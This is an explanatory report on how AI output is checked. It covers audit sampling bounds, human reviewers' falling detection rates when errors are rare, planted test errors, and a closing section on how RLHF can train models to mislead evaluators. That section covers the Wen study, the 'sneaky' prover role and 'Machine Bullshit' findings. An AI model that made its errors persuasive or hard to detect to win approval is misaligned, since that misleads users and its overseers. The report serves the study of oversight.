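The labels record people's preferences, and there is no independent way to check which proposal was better. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that were made after discussion and had strong confidence and a clear gap in scores. The 77% therefore comes from fairly clear cases, and the models still did poorly on them.

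Each kind of question needs its own audit, because an AI checker that is good at one kind may not be good at another. A checker might be excellent at confirming that a trial enrolled 148 patients but poor at judging whether a summary of 40 papers is fair.

### How much human review a reliability target requires

How many cases people have to review depends on whether the AI's low-confidence answers are the wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 750 medical questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An AI agent searched the patient's record and gave an answer with a confidence score. A policy then determined which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

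GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly by itself, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% accuracy for the AI and reviewers combined, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4, about a third more than the 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

The target was modest, since a system that meets it can still be wrong on almost a quarter of cases. People had to review at least 30% of the cases to reach it, for a gain of only a few points over the AI alone. Part of that review was a safety margin, because tests on new cases had to show that the result wasn't luck.

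The amount of review needed also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose an AI system is right on half of the cases it sends for review. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time add 40 correct answers per 100 cases, while reviewers who are right 80% of the time add only 30. In the calculations by Chatrath and colleagues, this drop in accuracy raised the required amount of review by 23 percentage points. An audit system must therefore allow for mistakes by the people who review the doubtful cases.

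### What a clean random sample can establish

If a share *p* of the accepted items is wrong, a random sample of *n* items will contain no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on the error rate, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an auditor checks 300 random items and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

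The bound rises if the auditor finds errors:

| Errors found in 300 random items | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

The total number of items hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Checking 300 items gives about the same bound on the error rate for a batch of 10,000 as for one of ten million, which is a large part of the appeal of audits.

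*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports an audit of AI judges that had labeled turns in conversations with business agents as grounded or ungrounded in the available evidence. Two people checked 60 labels of each kind without seeing the AI's verdicts or each other's. Both confirmed all 60 "grounded" labels, which by the 3/n rule puts the error rate for such labels below about 5%. The sample excluded disputed cases, so the bound doesn't cover those. Of the 60 "ungrounded" labels, one reviewer confirmed only 32 and the other only 30, so the AI judges' apparent accuracy depended heavily on which kind of label was audited.

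The bound is trustworthy because the items people check are chosen at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a more elaborate method that combines AI ratings with human checks of a random 5% to 15% of items. A team can look at the results as they come in and stop once the estimates are precise enough. In simulations, the estimates remained valid when the AI judges were biased and when they all failed on the same 8% of items, and the only effect of bad judges was that people had to label more items.

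Other methods choose the items for people to label instead of drawing them at random. *Metric Match* (2026) reduced the number of human labels needed for a given accuracy by 32.5% on average. Such methods can be worthwhile for comparing an AI judge with people, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to the samples they choose.

### Errors that a clean audit can miss

The 3/n rule assumes that the auditor recognizes every error in the sample. If the auditor's detection rate is *d*, the bound becomes:

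p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

If an auditor who catches 80% of errors finds none in a sample of 300 items, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.25%. Shafto's readers found and corrected 39% of errors of meaning, and at that detection rate the bound is about 2.6%. If the auditor can't see a kind of error at all, a clean sample gives no evidence about how common it is.

A random audit can also miss rare but severe errors. Suppose one accepted item in 10,000 contains an error that could seriously harm a patient. An audit of 300 items has only a 3% chance of including one, and a team would have to audit 30,000 items without finding such an error to establish that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. The team can reduce this risk by checking dangerous items more often, or by having a person check all of them, which in the literature review might mean every drug dose.

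Errors can also cluster. Suppose the team audits all 25 fields from each of 12 papers and finds no errors in the 300 fields. If the AI system sometimes reads the wrong version of a paper, one mistake can ruin many of that paper's 25 fields. For mistakes of this kind, the team has checked only 12 independent items, and up to about 22% of the papers could be affected. Drawing the 300 fields from all 40 papers would be better.

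An audit also applies only to the system the team tested. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that upgrading the model behind an AI judge doesn't always make the judge more reliable, so a new version needs a new audit.

### Confident errors and the need for something a person can judge

People who want to inspect the artifacts themselves object that if confidence scores decide which verdicts a person reviews, the AI checker's confident errors never reach anyone. This happened in Xu and colleagues' study when GPT-5-mini confidently answered subtasks about a deceptive transcript. A stricter confidence threshold helps only if the checker is less confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones.

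Asking the checker several times doesn't solve this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that one verdict from an AI judge matched the majority of 50 verdicts by the same judge 86.6% of the time, and that it took about 11 tries to reach 95%. Repetition makes the verdict more stable, but a model can make the same mistake each time. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) makes this objection to AI systems that verify their own work. Adding other models helps less than adding independent judges would, because the models share errors. One panel of nine AI judges, described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, was equivalent to about two independent votes.

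A random audit can catch confident errors because it selects items regardless of their confidence scores, but the auditor must still be able to judge each item. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that checking is easier than doing the work only when there is a bounded check, such as substituting a solution back into an equation. Without one, the person checking needs nearly all the skill required to do the task. AI is often most useful for work that has no such check, so auditing its hardest outputs may require scarce experts.

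The auditors need testing too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) criticizes the assumption that putting a person anywhere in the process turns an AI's claim into a verified one. It recommends treating human oversight as another stage of verification whose reliability has to be measured. A team could measure that reliability by seeding the audit sample with errors, which would also give an estimate of *d* in the formula above.

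AI checkers therefore change how many artifacts people inspect, but those artifacts must still be ones people can check. For each verdict, the AI checker should save the claim, the source passage and the specific question it answered. Small questions such as those from Wan and colleagues are useful even if they don't make the checker more sensitive, because a person can answer them independently. The auditor should answer them before seeing the checker's verdict or explanation, since people in the CSIRO experiment who relied on AI explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers.

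## Whether people keep finding errors when errors are rare

When an AI checker removes most of the errors, a person who audits its work has few left to find. In the earlier example, the AI critic accepted 924 of the table's 1,000 fields, and three of those were wrong. That is about 0.3%, close to the cancer rate in breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four per 1,000 women.

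People who favor human inspection usually rely on detection rates from experiments with many planted errors. Shafto's readers met about one error in every 15 words, and 30% of the answers in the CSIRO experiment were wrong. If people find the same share of errors when only one item in 300 is wrong, a team with a good AI system can use those rates. Skeptics expect people to find a smaller share when errors are rare, which would make human checking less effective as the AI improves.

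### The low-prevalence effect

Psychologists who study visual search have found many times that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known experiment, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in artificial baggage scans. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that people missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

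A higher miss rate doesn't mean that more errors get through, because there are fewer to miss. This table applies the 2005 rates to 10,000 items:

| Share of items that are wrong | Errors missed | Errors left | Errors left if people still missed only 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 350 | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 160 | 70 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 | 7 |

If an AI system improves from 10% wrong to 1% wrong, a checker with these miss rates lets through 30 errors instead of 160. But a team that measured the checker's detection rate when half the items had errors would expect only 7 errors to get through at the 1% rate.

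Experts show the effect too. In one clinical test that Kunar describes, researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into the normal workload, and trained readers missed it 30% of the time.

Tests with many errors to find may still be useful for choosing checkers. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a T among similar shapes. Their average score, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, was 56% when half of the displays contained a T and 40% when a tenth did. The two scores correlated at 0.67, so students who did well when targets were common also tended to do well when they were rare.

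### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe and Van Wert, whose theory Kunar summarizes, attribute the effect to two changes in behavior. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they say one is present (a shift in criterion), and they stop searching sooner. Eye tracking supports the second explanation, because people make fewer eye movements when targets are rare and more often never look at the target.

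When errors are rare, it is partly reasonable for people to require stronger evidence before flagging an item, because correct items far outnumber wrong ones. This becomes a problem when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a wrong drug dose, or when the checker thinks errors are rarer than they are.

Lijo calculates what that second mistake costs. Suppose a worker believes that the AI makes errors *m* times less often than it does, and spends less time checking as a result. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, the extra cost per draft, in minutes, is:

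κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

With κ at five minutes and *m* at ten, the worker saves about 12 minutes on each draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the missed errors. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. Under Lijo's assumed values, the loss is 33.5 minutes when the AI gets more than about 8.5% of drafts wrong, and smaller below that rate.

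Lijo also tested overtrust on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When its instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than it did with the true rate, and it missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate, it missed none. The behavior of an AI model that follows stated costs is weak evidence about people, but the result fits the theory that a checker's beliefs about the error rate affect how hard they look.

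A newer explanation is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 of them and in half of the displays for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or about something else.

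People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the statistical models accounted for mind wandering, target frequency often added little to the prediction of misses. Dewis and colleagues found this surprising and concluded, more cautiously, that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the effect of target frequency on misses.

Their caution seems right. The researchers didn't control when people's minds wandered, and rarity clearly increased mind wandering only on displays that contained a target, which is odd because people couldn't have known in advance which displays had one. Mind wandering also doesn't easily explain why people say "absent" sooner when targets are rare, since people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to answer. But if distraction is a large part of the problem, shorter checking sessions may help more than instructions to be careful.

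### Tests with faces, headlines and emails

Someone who compares a claim with the passage beside it doesn't have to search a cluttered image, as baggage screeners do. Stopping the search early should therefore matter less, but people could still miss errors if their attention wanders or if they need strong evidence before they call something an error.

The effect still occurs when people compare two things side by side. In *You shall not pass*, people checked faces against ID photos and made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, even when that kind made up 20% of the pairs.

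Some evidence also comes from text. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, showed people news feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines. After many true headlines, people were more likely to believe a false one, and after many false headlines, they were more likely to disbelieve a true one. They also made these errors faster than other errors. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, a paper on the same research, reports the same pattern in a second experiment that paid people for accuracy. But people had no source to check the headlines against and judged them by how plausible they seemed.

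People who handle email also miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare. Many phishing experiments can't show this because half of their emails are fraudulent. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, which also used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate emails, explains that realistic rates would require each participant to judge far more emails. Experiments on checking AI reports face the same difficulty, and none of the studies above varied how often a report or a program was wrong.

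### When more checkers make it worse

People who label data for AI systems often look for rare things, such as fraud or signs of disease. Companies commonly have several people label each item and take the majority answer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show that this can increase the number of rare items missed. They reanalyzed an experiment in which students labeled images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the majority answer from seven students was wrong on even more.

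The reason is simple. If each person independently finds a share *d* of the errors, a majority of three finds 3d² − 2d³:

| Each person finds | A majority of three finds | At least one of three finds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 30% | 22% | 66% |

A majority vote finds more errors than one person only when each person is more likely to find an error than to miss it. A team can avoid this problem by investigating every item that anyone marks, but then it also has to investigate everyone's false alarms. Three people who each wrongly mark 5% of correct items will together mark up to about 14% of them. Real checkers also tend to miss the same errors, so the last column is optimistic.

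Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. A third of the images each person saw had known answers, and people received feedback on those. The rest were unlabeled, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells for all 290 participants. The share of feedback images that showed cancerous cells was 20% for some participants and 50% for others.

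When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly marked 10% to 15% of the normal ones. When 50% were cancerous, individuals missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. The unlabeled images were equally likely to be cancerous in both groups, so the difference came from the feedback images.

The researchers also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. This let them correct the answers afterward with a formula that they fitted to the images with known answers:

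new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

The researchers first adjusted each person's answers separately, then averaged nine adjusted answers per image. In the group with 20% feedback, the averages were still too low. About three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. The researchers then adjusted the averages too, which moved many of these images above 50%.

After both adjustments, the groups of nine missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly marked only about 3% of the normal cells. Groups that gave yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The second adjustment was needed because adjusting only individual answers led to more misses. Probabilities may help less when a checker compares a number with its source, since that usually leaves less room for doubt than judging a cell by its appearance.

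### People overseeing a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people check an AI agent's code. Thirty-six participants each used the agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the supplied tests and included a comment explaining the fault. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

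Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. The time they took was a better guide than confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. They took an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

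Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but much of it couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would show nothing wrong. A charge followed by an equal refund would expose the fault, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in all 71 tasks:

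| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways, such as reading the code and editing it. The biggest loss came before anyone had seen evidence of a fault. An AI system could help by listing which requirements the tests cover and which they don't, so people know what else to try.

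A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure. The tasks also differed in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Across the whole study, however, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure.

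Two thirds of the agent's initial solutions were wrong, so the experiment is better evidence about recent experience than about rare errors. If one correct task is enough to make people less vigilant, though, a long run of correct work could do more harm. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen which of their first three solutions were wrong. Practice may explain part of that gain, and their confidence remained just as poor a guide.

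### Why most flags are false when errors are rare

Rare errors also make a checker's flags less reliable, even if the detection rate stays the same. Suppose 1% of 10,000 items are wrong, and a checker catches 85% of the wrong items but also flags 5% of the correct ones. The checker flags 85 of the 100 wrong items and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only about 15% of the 580 flags are right.

In general, if *p* is the share of items that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

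share of flags that are right = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each judged 146 emails. They recognized 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. The table shows what share of flags would be correct if these rates held as errors became rarer.

| Share of items that are wrong | Detection 85%, false alarms 5% | Phishing rates |
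|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 43% |
| 3% | 34% | 17% |
| 1% | 15% | 6% |

A colleague who investigates these flags will mostly find nothing wrong and may start to dismiss them. A stricter criterion would make the flags more reliable but let more errors through. With the same sensitivity (d′), the first checker could cut its false-alarm rate to 1%, which would raise the share of correct flags from 15% to 39%. But it would then miss about 36 of the 100 errors instead of 15.

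A better artifact can avoid this trade-off. If a clear source passage cuts false alarms to 0.5% and detection stays at 85%, about 63% of flags mark real errors. The passage also makes each false alarm quicker to dismiss.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Making people search longer or more widely hasn't worked well. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that forced people to wait before answering, or used an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Neither method removed the effect.

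Becker and colleagues had more success with probes, items with known targets mixed among the real ones. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of 150 displays. The researchers then added 50 displays that all contained a target, usually the same letter. Detection in the original displays rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms.

Detection of the letter that appeared in 80% of the probes rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another of their experiments, all the probes contained the same letter, and detection of the other letter didn't improve at all.

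Half the students saw the target circled after each probe, and the others got no feedback. Probes helped both groups, so the gain seems to come mainly from making targets feel more common. Feedback may still be worthwhile because people miss some probes, and a missed probe can't affect how common they think targets are. Without feedback, there was no gain for the less common letter.

The probes doubled the share of displays with a target, from 20% to 40%, which is a large increase. In a table with 1% of fields wrong, a team would have to plant errors in about 39% of the fields to reach 40%. Planting errors in another 1% would also double the error rate, but it's unclear whether going from 1% to 2% would help.

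An alternative is to show people short bursts in which targets are frequent. According to Peltier and Becker, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts with feedback improved detection, though they also increased false alarms. When Becker and colleagues put a burst of 50 displays in the middle of a session, detection rose without more false alarms, but their target, a T, was easy to recognize once people looked at it. A checker could start each session with a short set of known errors. The benefit may be modest, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding cases with known answers did not improve sensitivity over having two readers.

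Rewards can help a little. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, gave people more points for finding rarer targets. People found the rarer targets faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same, but rarity still affected performance more than the reward did. Earlier studies of rewards had produced conflicting results. A bonus for every flag would encourage false alarms, so it would be better to pay only for confirmed errors.

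Results on adding a second searcher are also mixed. Wolfe and colleagues found no benefit from having two people work together, while Kunar and colleagues found that two readers missed fewer cancers. Pairs reading in the same room were better at telling cancers from normal tissue, whereas the gain for pairs working separately came from a smaller shift in the criterion. Two readers also cost about twice as much as one.

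If the second checker is a machine, it seems better to show its marks after the person has looked. Kunar had students search mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer, with computer marks that were sometimes wrong. Students missed fewer cancers overall when the marks appeared after their own search than when they appeared from the start, with no increase in false alarms. When the marks were optional, students used them on only 34% of the images. People also tend to accept wrong answers that come with an AI explanation, so it is probably wise to let them look before showing an AI checker's output.

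### Asking for an answer instead of a tick

Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking people to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. When there was a target, people often picked it. But with this method people pick an item in every image, even when there is no target, and when other researchers followed up by asking whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned.

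Checking a table allows a better version of this. The checker reads the source passage and types in the sample size without seeing the AI's value, rather than ticking "correct" beside it, and a computer compares the two. Every passage contains a number to find, so the checker is no longer watching for something rare. If the AI's value is 184 and the checker types 148, the computer flags the mismatch whether or not the checker suspected an error.

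This is double data entry with a short source passage, so both workers can still make the same mistake. The AI system may also have picked the wrong passage.

The method takes longer than ticking boxes, and it doesn't suit questions such as whether a summary is fair. Before passing a summary as fair, the checker could write down the trial that most contradicts it. That resembles Taylor's instruction, so the effect may return when the checker decides whether the contradiction is serious.

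### Measuring the checker all the time

Seeded errors, also called probes, make errors feel more common and can also be used to measure what share of errors a checker finds. Airports already use them this way. Becker and colleagues describe software called Threat Image Projection, which adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterward that it was a test. In the US, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard must take more training. One study found that threat detection rose in airports that adopted the system.

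A team that checks AI output could plant five errors a day for each checker. After 20 working days it would have 100 results per checker, enough to estimate an 80% detection rate to within about eight percentage points. The team could then notice a fall to 60% that the checker would probably miss, because confidence is a poor guide to success. The software should tell the checker about each planted error after they respond, and restore the correct value before anyone uses the output.

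The measurement goes wrong if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Suppose a program plants errors by adding a digit to a sample size, so that 148 becomes 1,480, and the checker catches 95% of them. The AI's real errors are plausible numbers from the wrong group of patients, and the checker catches half of those. If the checker finds ten real errors, the team will calculate that there were 10 ÷ 0.95, or about 10.5, and conclude that almost none remain, when there are ten more.

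Unrealistic seeds could also make checking worse. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared in most probes. Checkers who get used to seeds with extra digits may likewise concentrate on odd-looking numbers and pay less attention to plausible ones. Conspicuous seeds might also lead checkers to stop searching early, as in the satisfaction-of-search experiments. It's better to copy real errors that earlier audits found, including omissions, and to update the seeds when the AI system changes.

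Even good planted errors measure detection only while a team keeps planting them. If the team plants errors for a month, finds that reviewers catch 80% of them and then stops, errors become rarer and the detection rate may fall without anyone knowing.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Settling the dispute needs an experiment in which people check real AI outputs. Researchers could give professional checkers an AI-written table with a source passage beside each field, and randomly assign them to versions in which 20%, 5% or 1% of the fields are wrong. The wrong fields should come from one pool of real AI errors, so that they are equally hard to find in every version. The researchers should also measure false alarms, to tell whether checkers who miss more errors are worse at telling wrong fields from correct ones or just less willing to flag fields.

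The version with a 1% error rate would take the most checking time. People in the CSIRO experiment took about 33 seconds per correct judgment with passages, so checking 600 fields would take about five and a half hours and expose each person to only six errors. Fifty checkers would see 300 errors in total over about 275 hours of work, enough to measure a detection rate of 80% to within about five percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if checkers differ a lot.

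Half of the checkers at each error rate should tick or reject the AI's value, and the other half should type in the value themselves. If checkers who tick detect about the same share of errors at a 1% error rate as at 20%, supporters of human inspection are right to rely on tests with many planted errors. If their detection rate is 20 percentage points lower at 1%, as the visual search results suggest it might be, teams that use ticks should keep seeded errors in the work permanently. If detection is lower at 1% for ticks but not for typed values, teams should have checkers type the value wherever a field has one.

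## Whether training AI to satisfy its checkers makes errors harder to see

Developers often train AI models on people's verdicts, so the models' errors can change depending on what people overlook. If people approve some wrong answers more often than others, training makes those wrong answers more common, even if nobody intends it. The detection rates from proofreading and data entry don't include this effect, because a typist who enters 1,480 instead of 148 doesn't learn which typos the proofreader overlooks.

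### How reward favors the hidden error

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to get high predicted ratings.

Suppose an AI system has to report the sample size of a trial that enrolled 148 patients, but a bad scan makes the number unreadable. The system sometimes writes 1,480 and sometimes 184, the number of patients screened. Checkers reject 1,480 in 95% of cases and 184 in 50%. If approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, the average reward is 0.05 for 1,480 and 0.50 for 184, so training favors 184 even though both answers are wrong.

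Developers usually penalize a model for moving far from its original behavior. With the standard penalty, training pushes the probability of each answer toward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

A smaller β allows larger changes. If the two wrong answers start out equally common and β is 0.2, then 184 becomes e^(0.45 ÷ 0.2), or about 9.5, times as common as 1,480. Checkers then catch about 54% of these errors, down from about 73%, although they are as careful as before.

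People also approve correct answers, so the same training can reduce the number of errors. Suppose the 1,000-field table contains only these two kinds of error, and training cuts their number from 30 to 20. Checkers would have missed about eight of the original 30, and they now miss about nine of the 20. Training on approval leaves more errors in the finished work only if the rise in the share that checkers miss outweighs the drop in total errors.

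### The 2024 experiment and its flaws

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program. For the story task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

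They then hired 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often than the original models', but the trained models were hardly more accurate. The table shows detection rates on questions that both versions of a model got wrong.

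| Task and reward | Errors detected before training | Errors detected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Stories, general preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 70% | 52% |

After training, the models' wrong answers were more convincing to the people checking them. On questions about stories, the original model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. On programming tasks, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a person wrote, while the trained model's could pass all of a person's tests and were harder to read. People spent slightly longer checking these programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the drop in their accuracy.

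A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could not score answers for correctness. With both flaws, the trained model could not learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

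They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't rerun that task. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators also work with limited information.

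The original result is therefore weak evidence about well-run training, but better evidence about training in which the judge can't tell right from wrong, which can easily happen outside an experiment. Someone who approves a summary without opening any of the 40 papers is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't seen the story. If a developer trains on such approvals, the model gets rewarded for sounding right. Evidence passages may therefore be as important when people rate outputs for training as when they check finished work. In another test, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

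*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase. But the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). Such writing is hard to check because a vague claim may not clearly conflict with any source.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

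Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a measure of error verifiability, which is how well a model's justification helps a reader judge whether its answer is right. A rater first judges the answer alone, and then a rater judges it with the justification. The measure, called v_bal, sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict was. It then averages the share of correct second verdicts across the groups:

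v_bal = (sum of the four shares) ÷ 4

Each group counts equally, so a model that is usually right doesn't get a high score just because raters accept everything. A rater who accepts every answer scores 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones, which averages to a v_bal of 0.5.

The researchers used three AI models as raters and sampled 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, two on mathematics and three on factual knowledge. They followed two small models through their training. The table shows the results for one of these models, Tulu 3.1, on grade-school math. Developers train the model on example answers in the second stage and on pairs of answers, one preferred over the other, in the third.

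| | Original model | After examples | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 32% | 66% | 82% | 88% |
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers accepted at first | 70% | 72% | 60% | 66% |
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers rejected at first | 90% | 87% | 82% | 83% |
| Correct verdicts on right answers rejected at first | 63% | 87% | 89% | 90% |
| Correct verdicts on right answers accepted at first | 72% | 96% | 98% | 97% |
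| v_bal | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that verifiability stagnates while accuracy improves. But in this case v_bal rose by 0.10 over the whole of training, because raters became much better at confirming right answers. They became worse at rejecting wrong ones, and most of that decline occurred during preference training, as the reward mechanism would predict. Sensitivity (d′), roughly calculated from the group averages, was about 2.2 both just before preference training and in the final model. The main change was that raters needed more evidence before they called an answer wrong, like the people with AI explanations in the CSIRO experiment.

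In a comparison of seven finished models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower v_bal scores. On grade-school math, OLMo2-7B was right 75% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.76, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.57. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which was right on 90% of the harder math problems and had the highest v_bal of the seven on them (0.83). The most accurate models' scores also depend on very few errors. For example, DeepSeek-V3 got only about eight of the 200 grade-school problems wrong. A strong model's remaining errors may be on harder questions, so the comparison can't show that training hid them.

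Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style didn't reliably help. The researchers tried numbered steps, formal prose and simplified prose, and all three lowered v_bal on grade-school math for every model tested, by up to 0.08. They also reworded the answers the models were least confident in to sound more uncertain, but hedging every answer worked about as well, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. None of these changes added information about whether an answer was right.

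Two methods that did add information worked better. For math, a model compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to mention any disagreements. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 in all six tests, but it didn't reliably help with factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten justification included the stronger model's objections. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09, though the gains may come partly from raters accepting the stronger model's verdict.

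The human evidence is limited. Nineteen students judged answers to 40 competition problems, with half the answers wrong, and were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. With only about 150 judgments in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. The justifications evidently didn't help these students much, but the study didn't test whether people find errors harder to spot after a model has had more training.

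### Training a model to be checkable

Rewarding a model only for correct answers removes the incentive to persuade, but it can make the model's solutions harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on grade-school math. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training.

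The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, called the prover, and a smaller one, called the verifier. It uses problems with known answers, and each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
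3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round from the original models.

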